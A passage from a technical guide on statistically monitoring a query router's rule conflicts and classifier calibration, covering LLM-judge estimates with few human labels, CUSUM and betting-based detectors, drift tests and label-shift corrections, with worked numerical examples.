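Adding exclusivity constraints helps estimate accuracy when there are many classifiers. Platanios and colleagues tested their method on 553,940 noun phrases and seven exclusive categories, with six classifiers. Its error estimates were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points per classifier (0.152 in total), compared with 3.8 points for the next best method. A router with one signal per category gives such a method much less information. Even a perfect accuracy estimate would show only how often a signal is wrong, not whether the resulting action did harm.

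### Auditing with few labels

Measuring harm requires reading the co-firings, and 4,000 a day is too many for a person, so a language model can read them instead. Suppose the model labels 30% of the 4,000 harmful. The operator also has people review a random sample of 200. In that sample, the model labels 64 harmful (32%) and people label 52 harmful (26%). The model's rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the corrected rate for all co-firings is 30% − 6% = 24%, or 960 harmful conflicts a day.

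This method, *prediction-powered inference*, takes most of its data from the judge and uses the human labels to remove the judge's average error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the human-labelled queries are a random sample. User complaints aren't a random sample, because people complain mainly when something has gone wrong.

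The variance of the estimate is

p(1 − p)/n + (D − (p − h)²)/m,

where the judge calls a share p of n queries harmful, people would call a share h harmful, m queries have human labels, and the judge and people disagree on a share D. If they disagree on 28 of the 200 queries, the 95% interval is about 19% to 29%. The human labels alone give 20% to 32%. The judge has therefore improved the precision only as much as about 60 extra human labels would have. If the two disagreed on more than about 19% of queries, this version would be less precise than ignoring the judge.

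A small change removes that risk. The operator gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = 26% + λ × (30% − 32%).

A weight of 1 gives the 24% above, and a weight of 0 gives the human figure. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight keeps its variance no higher than that of human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.6, which gives 24.8% with an interval of roughly 20% to 29%. That is as precise as about 350 human labels.

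These labels apply to only one pair of rules. An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of harmful cases it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of harmless cases it clears. In the example, these are 84.6% and 86.5%, which gives an estimate of 23.2%. The operator could measure both figures once and reuse them for every pair if the judge were equally good on all of them.

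*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test on biology exam questions in which sharing a judge's calibration between two models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. The paper measures a judge's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a judge that guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The judge in this test, based on Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 when it marked one model's answers but only 0.09 when it marked the other's. Errors from shared calibration grow in proportion to 1/J.

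A judge could easily be good at spotting misrouted physics questions and bad at spotting skipped privacy checks, so each pair of rules needs its own human labels. At 200 labels per pair, 1,000 conflicting pairs would require 200,000 labels. A better approach is to label perhaps ten pairs, chosen using co-firing rates, likely harm and soft shadowing, which would require 2,000 labels.

The ordinary formula is also unsuitable if the operator keeps adding labels to whichever pair looks worst. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most of these methods assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. Extensions exist for cases where it does.

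### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

An audit covers one period, and the harmful share may rise afterwards. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) turn the corrected estimate into a continuous monitor in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. They tested it on the errors of single models. For a pair of rules, the error would be a co-firing that was resolved wrongly.

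The monitor first uses data from before deployment to calculate an upper limit on the normal error rate. At each later step, it receives a small batch of inputs with true labels and a larger batch without them. A second model, the judge, labels both batches, and the monitor corrects the judge's figure as in the audit. It then averages the corrected figures since deployment and calculates a lower limit for the true average, using one of Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences. It raises an alarm when

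lower limit on the average error since deployment > upper limit on the normal error + tolerance.

The monitor chooses the judge's weight from the last 60 steps, never from the current one, because otherwise the estimate could become biased.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the average error never exceeds the normal level by more than the tolerance, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most the sum of two probabilities that the operator sets, one for each limit. This holds however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the inputs with and without true labels are drawn at random from the same traffic. In most of their experiments the sum was 25%, which is high for a system that wakes an engineer. Their approximate formula for a shift that is present from the start suggests that reducing the larger probability from 20% to 5% would make detection take about 1.9 times as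 long.

In the main language-model test, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step had one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers added questions that the model couldn't answer. The average error crossed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for a version that used only the true labels. In runs without a harmful shift, the false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target.

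The advantage was similar on images. Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, and the average error crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only version at about step 800, while a method that used no new labels raised no alarm during the test. When the monitored model was also used as the judge, the alarm again came at about step 760, compared with step 790 for labels alone.

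Better judges led to earlier alarms. The table gives the average alarm step in the question-answering test, first with the judge's weight fixed at 1 and then with the adjusted weight:

| Judge | Fixed weight | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

The monitor was hardly faster with the weakest judge and a fixed weight than with true labels alone. With GPT-4.1 and an adjusted weight, it needed about 80 fewer steps, and so about 80 fewer human labels. Current models are much stronger than any of these judges and would probably save more labels.

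A poor judge can make the monitor slower. An error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate with a weight of 1 can range from −1 to 2, which loosens the confidence limits. The judge has to reduce the variance enough to make up for that. In a further test with an inaccurate judge, the fixed-weight monitor could be slower than the labels-only version, while the adjusted one was about as fast as the labels-only version.

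Much of the delay comes from the running average rather than the judge. In the question-answering test, the average took 80 steps to cross the limit after the hard questions arrived, because it still included 200 good steps. The wait grows with the length of the good period. Suppose the harmful share of co-firings is 24% for 200 days and then jumps to 44%, with a tolerance of 10 points. The average passes 34% only after another 200 days, so even a monitor with perfect information would wait that long. Restarting the average every month would shorten the wait, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

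For the mathematics and science pair, 500 steps of 16 queries would take two days at 4,000 co-firings a day, and people would have to label 500 of the 8,000 queries. The coding and customer-support pair co-fires only 200 times a day, so the same number of steps would take 40 days. Such a monitor also tracks only the share of co-firings that are harmful, so if co-firing doubled while that share stayed at 24%, the number of harmful conflicts would double without an alarm.

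## Detecting a change in the pattern of firing

A monitor of the harmful share of co-firings can't detect a rise in their number, so the operator also has to watch the co-firing rate. As explained earlier, a change in traffic can raise that rate without any fault in the rules or classifiers. Take a pair that co-fires on 30% of physics queries and 0.1% of all other queries. When physics makes up 2% of traffic, the co-firing rate is

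0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.7%.

If a university physics course starts using the service and physics grows to 10% of traffic, the same calculation gives a co-firing rate of 3.1%. At a million queries a day, that is 31,000 co-firings instead of 7,000. The service does misroute more queries, but retraining the classifiers would be the wrong fix.

To separate the two causes, the operator can measure the co-firing rate within each group of queries and weight the rates by the groups' old shares of traffic. In this example the result stays at 0.7%, because the rates within the groups haven't changed. If the science classifier had changed and the pair now co-fired on 45% of physics queries, the result would be 1.0%. This only works if the operator can identify physics queries without the science signal, since a fault in that signal would also change which queries fall in each group. Grouping queries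 by the customer or application that sent them is often good enough.

### Comparing recent scores with a reference

Most change detectors compare a recent window of data with a reference. For a single score, the usual measure of difference is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) explains step by step. For each possible score x, the detector calculates the shares of reference and recent queries that score below x. The KS statistic is the largest gap between these two shares. If 95% of reference queries and 80% of recent ones score below 0.5 for mathematics, and the gap is smaller at every other score, the statistic is 0.15.

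The operator must also choose the reference. A fixed reference, collected when the system was known to work, makes slow changes visible because the gap between it and the recent window keeps growing. A reference that trails the recent window adapts to harmless trends, but it can also adapt to a slow deterioration and hide it.

An ordinary significance test gives the wrong alarm threshold for a live monitor because consecutive windows share most of their queries and the monitor tests again after each window. Hinder and colleagues also point out this problem. Leong, in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found thresholds by simulation instead. For each classifier, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest KS statistic in each stream, and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those maxima.

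Leong then tested the detector on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, with 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for a total of 800 runs. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shifted prompts were paraphrases of harmful requests, harmful requests rewritten in Singlish, published jailbreaks, prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier, and harmful text placed inside a long harmless document.

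In 86.8% of runs, the detector raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. In the other 13.2%, it raised an alarm before the shift began or also raised one on the matching stream. It eventually raised an alarm on every shifted stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 queries.

These shifts were artificial and very large. The stream changed from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which a classifier for harmful content should detect. The fifth kind of shift was even more unusual, because the software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters. In 200 of the 300 examples, the classifiers received only the harmless wrapping, and the detector responded to that. The experiment measured how quickly the detector picks up a change in the distribution of scores, not whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

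A rise in physics from 2% to 10% of traffic is a much smaller change. It can move at most 8% of queries across any given score, so it adds no more than 0.08 to the KS statistic. For one of Leong's classifiers, the alarm threshold at a window of 100 was 0.19 with a reference of 500 scores and 0.29 with a reference of 100. A monitor with these settings would usually miss this change, even though it more than quadrupled the co-firing rate. A longer window would help but would delay detection.

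False alarms would also be a problem at this volume. On the 500-query streams without a shift, the detector raised false alarms in 2% of runs for the best classifier and 9.5% for the worst. If the same rates held on a million queries a day, the detector would raise 40 to 190 false alarms a day for each signal.

Ordinary variety in the traffic causes more false alarms. Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including creative writing, code and long conversations, and ran the detector with its old threshold. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. After Leong recalibrated the threshold on the mixed traffic, the rate fell to 2.6%. An operator should therefore calibrate on recorded live traffic rather than on the queries used to develop the classifier. The recording should cover at least a full week, because some kinds of prompts, such as homework questions, probably arrive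 mostly on weekday evenings.

### Changes that single-score tests miss

A change in how two rules overlap doesn't have to change either rule's own firing rate. In the following example, mathematics fires on 5% of queries and science on 4%, both before and after the change, while co-firing triples:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both fire | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Only mathematics fires | 4.8% | 4.4% |
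| Only science fires | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Neither fires | 91.2% | 91.6% |

The two classifiers could start firing together more often, with no change in how often each one fires, if users asked more questions about quantum mechanics and fewer about pure algebra and chemistry. Separate charts of the two firing rates would stay flat. If the distribution of each score also stayed the same, separate KS tests would not detect the change however long they ran.

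Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, compared testing each variable separately with testing all variables jointly. In their five families of artificial data streams, the relation between inputs and class labels changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The joint tests detected the change in all five families. The KS test on each variable detected it in three families and missed it in every stream of the other two.

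This fits the argument, but it doesn't prove that the joint tests responded to a change in dependence. The researchers included the class label among the variables, and they warn that a change in how common each class was may explain some of the success. Further runs, for example with the labels shuffled, would be needed to separate the two explanations. The researchers also didn't test pairs of rules, but for a pair the point follows by arithmetic from the table above.

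One joint test that Pullu and colleagues used is *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function that gives two similar queries a value near 1 and two very different queries a value near 0. For a window and a reference, the test calculates

average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between the two.

If both sets of queries come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To decide whether a result is large enough to be suspicious, the software pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and checks how often a random split gives a result at least as large as the original.

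An operator can apply this test to embeddings of the queries or to the rules' scores. On embeddings, it detects when users start asking about new things, even if no score has changed. Leong tried this on 120 shifted streams, and the test detected every shift once a full window of 100 shifted queries was available. Between 0% and 10% of windows without a shift raised a false alarm, depending on the classifier. But new topics don't necessarily affect co-firing, and an alarm about embeddings doesn't show which pair of rules is affected. On the mathematics and science scores together, the test treats each query as a point in a plane, so it can detect that high scores on both have become more common.

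Conflicts are rare, so a change in how often they occur can be hard to detect. Pullu and colleagues also tested a fast version of MMD on a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol, after altering some of the labels. When they changed between 5% and 10% of the labels, the test flagged 80.4% of the affected segments and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When they changed between 0.29% and 0.57%, it flagged no affected segment, although each segment had about 2.75 million rows. A rise in co-firing from 0.2% to 0.6% involves a similarly small share of queries. The test might do better on data about rule pairs, but an operator who cares about a particular pair shouldn't rely on a general test to find such a change.

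On the Trendyol data, the KS test on each variable raised an alarm on every segment, including those that had not changed. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to two columns of identifiers, whose values differed between the reference and the later segments because of how they had drawn the samples. A firing record has similar columns, such as the time and the session key, and the operator should leave them out of the comparison.

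### Adding up evidence about one pair

For a chosen pair of rules, the monitor can work directly with the co-firing indicator, which is 1 if both rules fire on a query and 0 otherwise. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence that the co-firing rate has risen. *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud* (2026) names surgery as the first major field to use a CUSUM for yes-or-no events. Statisticians used it to track whether a surgeon's patients had begun to die more often than expected.

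The operator first states the normal rate and the raised rate that the detector should find quickly. Let these be 0.2% and 0.6%. Each query then changes the total by the logarithm of how much more likely its result is at the raised rate:

- A co-firing adds ln(0.006/0.002) ≈ 1.10.
- Any other query subtracts about 0.004, because ln(0.994/0.998) ≈ −0.004.

If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long quiet period can't push the total low enough to hide a later change. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, here 11.5.

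At the normal rate, the total falls by about 0.0018 per query on average and stays near zero most of the time. At the raised rate, it rises by an average of 0.006 × 1.10 − 0.994 × 0.004, or about 0.0026 per query. It reaches the alarm level after about 11.5/0.0026 ≈ 4,400 queries, about 27 of which will be co-firings. At a million queries a day, this takes just over six minutes, or more than ten hours if the operator evaluates both rules on only 1% of traffic.

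A higher alarm level gives fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. Evans and G'Sell (2021), in *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift*, explain that detectors are usually judged by how short their average delay is for a given minimum average time to a false alarm. When the observations are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

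### The false-alarm guarantee

The alarm level of 11.5 comes from a guarantee that Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* with the betting argument used earlier for confidence sequences. In this version, a new gambler arrives with one unit of money at every query and bets that the rate has risen. A co-firing triples each gambler's money, and any other query reduces it by 0.4%. If the true rate is 0.2% or lower, these bets aren't profitable on average, so the gamblers' expected combined wealth is at most the money they brought, which is one unit per query. Their wealth therefore takes an average of at least 99,000 queries to reach 99,000 units.

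The CUSUM total is the logarithm of the richest gambler's wealth, apart from the resets to zero. One gambler can't have more than all of them combined, so an alarm level of ln(99,000), or about 11.5, guarantees an average of at least 99,000 queries before a false alarm.

That sounds poor for a service with a million queries a day, since it would allow ten false alarms daily. But the guarantee is very cautious here. Gamblers who arrive a few queries apart have nearly the same wealth, so the richest one usually holds only a small part of the total. If queries are independent and the rate is exactly 0.2%, the average is closer to 78 million queries, or 78 days. The figures in the last two columns are approximations for independent queries:

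| Alarm level | Guaranteed queries per false alarm | Queries per false alarm if independent | Delay after a rise to 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,100 | 870,000 | 2,700 |
| 9 | 8,100 | 6.4 million | 3,500 |
| 11.5 | 99,000 | 78 million | 4,400 |

Raising the level from 7 to 11.5 makes false alarms about 90 times rarer but increases the delay by only about 60%. During the extra 1,700 queries, a pair that co-fires on 0.6% of queries causes only about 10 more conflicts. When in doubt, operators should therefore choose a higher level, unless even a few more conflicts would do serious damage.

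Shin and colleagues allow queries to depend on one another. For this detector, it is enough that the next query never has more than a 0.2% chance of co-firing, whatever came before it. Independent queries at the normal rate meet this condition, but queries from the same conversation don't, because one co-firing makes another more likely. Eleven co-firings in quick succession are enough to reach 11.5, so a single student with a long problem sheet could set off the alarm, as could copies of a popular jailbreak prompt.

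As with confidence sequences, the operator can avoid this by using one random query per session and counting identical prompts once. The operator can also keep every query and find the alarm level by experiment. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) does this for a CUSUM on sunspot counts, which also depend on one another. For a router, software would cut the firing records from a quiet month into blocks long enough to hold whole conversations, join randomly chosen blocks into artificial streams, and run the detector on them. It would then raise the alarm level until false alarms were as rare as the operator wanted. The method treats everything in that month as normal, including any conflict that had already begun.

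### Errors in the normal rate

The normal rate of 0.2% is an estimate from 20 co-firings in 10,000 queries, and its Wilson interval runs from 0.13% to 0.31%. If the true rate is 0.25%, the average time to a false alarm falls from 78 million independent queries to under 3 million. If the rate stays above about 0.36%, the total rises on average and will eventually trigger an alarm.

Small changes in traffic can have this effect. For the pair that co-fires on 30% of physics queries and 0.1% of others, the overall rate is 0.2% when physics makes up about 0.3% of traffic. If physics grows to 0.9% of traffic, the rate rises above 0.36%. If this happens every evening, the operator can give the detector a separate normal rate for each hour of the week. The guarantee still holds as long as no hour's true rate exceeds the normal rate set for that hour.

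Leong found a similar sensitivity in a betting test on classifier scores. The test has one gambler, who starts at the beginning and never restarts, so it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm rather than the average time between false alarms. It requires the normal average score. In simulations with a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the test used the true average, but it reached 4.5% with an average estimated from 500 scores and 2.2% with one estimated from 2,000.

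The operator may not want to state a normal rate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a review of betting methods, describes a detector built from confidence sequences that looks for a change from any average to any other. The detector has to estimate the old rate from the stream, so for a rare pair, a change in the first few thousand queries would be hard to find.

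### Unknown changes and many pairs

A detector tuned to 0.6% also finds other increases, but at different speeds. With an alarm level of 11.5, it needs about 650 queries if the rate jumps to 2%, and about 17,000 if it rises only to 0.4%. To cover a range of increases, the operator can run several detectors with different raised rates and average their gamblers' wealth. Shin and colleagues show that such an average keeps the guarantee. With three detectors, each one's wealth counts for a third, so the best of them has to reach 12.6 instead of 11.5 to trigger the alarm on its own. At a true rate of 0.6%, this adds at most about 420 queries.

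None of these detectors responds to a fall in the rate, which also deserves attention because it might mean that one of the two signals has stopped working. A fall takes longer to confirm than a rise because each query without a co-firing is weak evidence. A detector tuned to detect a drop from 0.2% to a third of that rate would need about four times as many queries as the detector for a threefold rise.

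Averaging also helps when there are many pairs. If each of 1,000 conflicting pairs had its own CUSUM with a threshold of 11.5, false alarms would arrive 1,000 times as often, or about 13 times a day if queries were independent. Averaging the wealth over all pairs restores the guarantee of 99,000 queries for the whole system, even though the pairs share rules and queries. A single pair then has to reach 11.5 + ln(1,000) ≈ 18.4 to raise the alarm alone, which takes about 7,100 queries instead of 4,400.

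Leong provides some evidence that CUSUM detects weak, lasting changes better than a window does, although the tests were simulations on single scores. When 12% of the scores came from harmful prompts, CUSUM detected the change in every stream, after an average of 88 queries. The KS detector with a window of 100 detected it in 55% of streams, after 1,421 queries. At 4%, CUSUM still detected the change but took about 930 queries. The KS detector reached 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the scores came from harmful prompts.

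CUSUM's reliability on varied traffic is less certain. In one run on the mixed harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate rose to 100%. In another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong didn't find out why and doesn't claim that CUSUM is robust. One would expect a rate of 100% if the mixed prompts scored slightly higher on average than the detector's normal level, because CUSUM keeps adding up even a small excess. For a pair of rules, the hourly normal rates described above would reduce this risk.

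### Recognising a change in the mix of queries

When the co-firing rate rises, the operator wants to know whether the mix of queries has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows that some common monitors almost never detect such a change. The study covers language models that choose one answer from a list, such as the subject of a news story. In one test, some classes became 10 or 100 times as common as others. Detectors based on the model's confidence or the queries' embeddings detected between 0% and 1% of these changes, because each story still looked familiar and the model was as confident as before.

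A simple count of the model's answers worked much better. The test takes the last 50 predicted labels and compares the number in each class with the number that the reference would predict:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)²/expected.

The detector that Saeed and colleagues tested caught the change in 95% of streams for a small model and 99% for a larger one, after about 36 items. When only half of the later items came from the altered mix, it caught the change in 80% and 86% of streams. Its false-alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target.

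This result differs from Leong's, where scores revealed a change from harmless to harmful prompts within about 40 queries, because the two studies tracked different scores. Leong's monitor tracked the probability of one fixed class, "harmful", which rises when that class becomes more common. Saeed and colleagues tracked the model's confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, which can stay at 0.9 while the answers change from mostly sports to mostly business. A router's monitor should therefore record each signal's score separately, not just the confidence of the winning rule.

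Saeed and colleagues tested models that give each item one label, whereas a router's rules can fire together. The closest equivalent for a router is to count how often each subject signal fires. If physics normally makes up 2% of traffic, a perfect physics signal would fire on 5 of 250 queries. After the rise to 10%, it would fire on about 25. Physics alone would then add (25 − 5)²/5 = 80 to χ², far more than chance would produce.

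The same formula can test a pair of rules, using the four rows of the earlier table as classes. A window of 50 queries is much too short for this, because it would contain only 0.1 co-firings on average. In 2,500 queries, the operator would expect 5 co-firings at the old rate and 15 at the new one. χ² would then be about 22, and 20 of that would come from the row in which both rules fire. The other three rows would add only about 2, which is a good reason to watch the co-firing count directly.

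Evans and G'Sell offer a faster test for a change in class proportions by running CUSUM on a classifier's scores. They assume that the queries within each class stay the same and that the classifier was calibrated before the change. If a class grows from a share q of traffic to a share r, each query with score s multiplies the gambler's wealth by

(r/q − (1 − r)/(1 − q)) × s + (1 − r)/(1 − q).

For physics growing from 2% to 10%, each query multiplies the wealth by about 4.08s + 0.92, where s is its physics score. A query with a score of 0.89 multiplies the wealth by 4.6, and one with a score of 0 reduces it by 8%. With a perfect classifier and an alarm level of 11.5, the detector would detect the growth after about 140 queries. A CUSUM on the co-firing indicator, tuned to the resulting rise from 0.7% to 3.1%, would need about 500 queries.

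The order of the two alarms can help the operator find the cause. If the physics alarm comes first and the co-firing rate among physics queries is still 30%, the increase in physics queries explains the rise in co-firing. If co-firing rises while the share of physics stays the same, the cause is probably a change in one of the classifiers or in the kind of physics questions that users ask. This method fails if the physics signal has changed and now gives high scores to ordinary mathematics questions. Both alarms would then go off even though the traffic had not changed, and the operator could discover the mistake only with correct labels for some of the queries.

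## Detecting calibration loss when the traffic or the model changes

An operator cannot detect some failures from the firing records. One is when the correct labels change but the queries stay the same, as happened when the operator in the earlier example bought a better mathematics model and wanted it to handle physics calculations.

### The limit of monitoring without labels

A monitor that reads only queries and scores can't detect such a change. The classifier calculates each score from the query, so everything the monitor reads depends only on which queries arrive. If the distribution of queries stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from them, and the probability of an alarm doesn't change. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks will still raise an alarm in only 1% of weeks after the change.

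The prediction-powered monitor described earlier can detect the change only because people label some of the queries. A second classifier doesn't help detect it, because its scores depend on the same queries. A language model that judges the router's decisions doesn't help either, unless somebody tells it about the new policy. Users may respond to worse answers by rephrasing their questions, which a monitor could notice, but then the distribution of queries has changed too.

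*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated the limit on records of 1.37 million loans. Four monitors tracked the applicants' data, the credit model's scores and two measures of its confidence. The monitors responded when Solozobov altered the applicants' data. When only the loans' outcomes changed, all four readings stayed the same in every period, as they had to, because none of them uses outcomes. This limit matters in consumer credit because a lender may wait one to three years to learn whether a borrower repays.

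Solozobov also lists disagreement between models as a way to detect this kind of change. By the proof above, that can work only if at least one of the models has learned from the new labels.

### Corrections that need no new labels

Operators can learn more from unlabelled traffic if they know something about how it changed. A classifier can lose its calibration even in an input shift, where each query keeps its correct label. Suppose a classifier gives a group of queries a score of 0.8 for mathematics. Half are school exercises, all of which are mathematics, and half are engineering questions, 60% of which are mathematics. The score is calibrated, because 80% of the group is mathematics. If engineering questions grow to three quarters of the group, only 70% of it is mathematics, but the score is still 0.8.

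The operator can work out the 70% from the old labels by importance weighting, counting each old school exercise as half a query and each old engineering question as one and a half. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models as judges, gives two conditions for this method: the relation between queries and labels must stay the same, and the old data must cover the new queries. If a new customer sends accounting questions and the old sample has none, weighting can't correct for the missing data.

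For a shift of class proportions, there is a simple correction. It follows from Bayes' theorem, which *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses to set up the problem. If a class grows from a share q of traffic to a share r, then

new odds = old odds × (r/(1 − r)) / (q/(1 − q)),

where the odds are a probability divided by 1 minus that probability. If the class rises from 1% to 10% of traffic, the odds grow by a factor of (0.1/0.9)/(0.01/0.99) = 11. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, which become 11, so the corrected score is 11/12, or about 0.92.

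Counting queries gives the same answer. Suppose that in the old traffic, 100 members of the class and 100 other queries scored 0.5. The class has since grown from 1% to 10% of traffic, and other queries have fallen from 99% to 90%. In the same volume of traffic, about 1,000 members and 91 other queries now score 0.5, so about 92% of the queries with that score are members of the class.

An operator who doesn't know the new share can estimate it from the firing rate, because

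firing rate = r × true-positive rate + (1 − r) × false-positive rate.

A detector that flags 85% of queries in the class and 5% of other queries flags 5.8% of all traffic when the class makes up 1% of it, and 13% when the class makes up 10%. If the operator knows both error rates and sees 13% of traffic flagged, they can solve for the class's share of traffic, r = 10%.

This assumes that the queries within each class look the same as before and that the classifier hasn't changed. If the class stayed at 1% but the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 12.3%, the detector would also fire on 13% of traffic. The operator would then multiply the odds by 11 even though the scores had become less reliable.

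*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair on classifiers that sort users' requests by intent and act only when a prediction seems reliable enough. The target was at least 90% correct. When requests outside the known intents rose to 30% of traffic, the old settings got only 75.3% right. Reweighting with the true class proportions raised this to 93.5%, but the system then acted on only 45.5% of requests. With estimated proportions, it acted on 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% right, below the target.

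An operator therefore has to know what kind of shift has occurred before choosing a correction. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a related problem. If nothing restricts how the data may have changed, the operator has to label some of the new queries.

### The calibration chart

Labels for live queries usually arrive late, for example from reviewers working through a random sample. A monitor can then compare them with the classifier's original scores.

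Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, do this with a CUSUM. Their chart tests whether the scores p are still correct or whether a distorted version of them now fits the labels better:

g(p) = δpᵞ / (δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

The number δ multiplies the odds, and γ stretches or compresses the log-odds. If both are 1, the scores are correct. The class-proportion correction above has the same form, with δ = 11 and γ = 1. If γ is below 1, the scores are too extreme. For example, γ = 1/2 with δ = 1 turns a score of 0.9 into 0.75.

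The operator chooses δ and γ to describe the distortion that the chart should detect quickly. For each labelled query, the chart adds to its total the natural logarithm of the label's probability under g(p) divided by its probability under p. With γ = 1/2 and a score of 0.9, a positive label changes the total by ln(0.75/0.9) ≈ −0.18, and a negative label by ln(0.25/0.1) ≈ +0.92. If the score is right, 90% of such queries are positive and the total falls by about 0.07 per query on average. If only 75% are positive, it rises by about 0.09.

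The alarm level depends on the incoming scores. At each step, software simulates thousands of label sequences in which the scores are correct, calculates the total for each, and sets the level so that a chosen share of them exceeds it. The software then drops the sequences that exceeded the level, so the chance of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays about the same.

In Franck and colleagues' simulations, the chance of a false alarm was 0.5% per step, which should mean one every 200 steps on average. The simulated average was between 205 and 234 steps. They then doubled or halved the odds or the log-odds. With one labelled prediction per step, the chart detected the change after an average of 28 to 43 steps. These delays are probably optimistic, because each chart was set to detect the same distortion they had introduced.

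The researchers also tested the chart on a neural network that separates photographs of vehicles from those of animals. They trained the network on 40,000 images without birds or aeroplanes, and corrected its scores using other images without them. The chart raised no alarm during the next 3,500 images, which also contained no birds or aeroplanes. From image 3,501, half of the images showed a bird or an aeroplane. The chart raised an alarm at image 3,533, although the chance of a false alarm was set to only one in 100,000 per step. When the network was trained on every type of image, the chart raised no alarm in 7,500 images.

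The test resembles a router whose users start asking about a new subject, but its conditions favoured detection. Labels were available immediately, and the new types made up half of the traffic at once. If they had made up 1%, the alarm would have taken much longer. The charts for scores that were too extreme and scores that were too low detected the change, but the charts for the opposite distortions missed it. An operator who doesn't know which distortion to expect should therefore run all four.

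### PITMonitor

The calibration chart requires scores that are correct at the start. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor, which only tests for a change in how scores relate to outcomes. It was designed for models that predict a range of values, such as tomorrow's temperature. For each outcome, it calculates the probability the model had given to that value or a lower one. If the actual temperature was 20 degrees and the model had given a 70% chance of 20 or less, the result is 0.7. These results are called probability integral transforms, or PITs.

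If the model's calibration is stable, the PITs keep the same distribution, even if the model is always wrong in the same way. Each new PIT is then equally likely to take any rank among those so far. PITMonitor converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1 and sorts these numbers into 100 bins. An imaginary gambler bets on which bin the next number will fall into, putting more money on the bins that have come up most often. While calibration is stable, every bin is equally likely and the bets are fair. After a change, some bins become more likely than others, and the gambler can profit once the pattern is clear.

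Since nobody knows when the change will come, the monitor divides one unit of money among gamblers who start at different times. The gambler who starts at step t gets 1/(t(t + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The monitor raises an alarm when their combined wealth reaches 20 units. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after it. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. ADWIN, an older detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, did better, with 0.9% false alarms and 99.1% detection. It was also faster:

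| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay | ADWIN's average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local at first, then spreading | 1,919 | 115 |

PITMonitor's guarantee covers an unlimited stream, whereas ADWIN's low false-alarm rate was measured over only 2,500 stable observations. An operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm might still prefer ADWIN.

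PITMonitor does not raise an alarm for a classifier that has been badly calibrated from the start, and it may raise one when calibration improves. PITs from after a change are also included in the comparison, so the evidence of the change gradually weakens, and a change after a long stable period can be hard to detect. The guarantee assumes independent observations, but queries from the same conversation are not independent.

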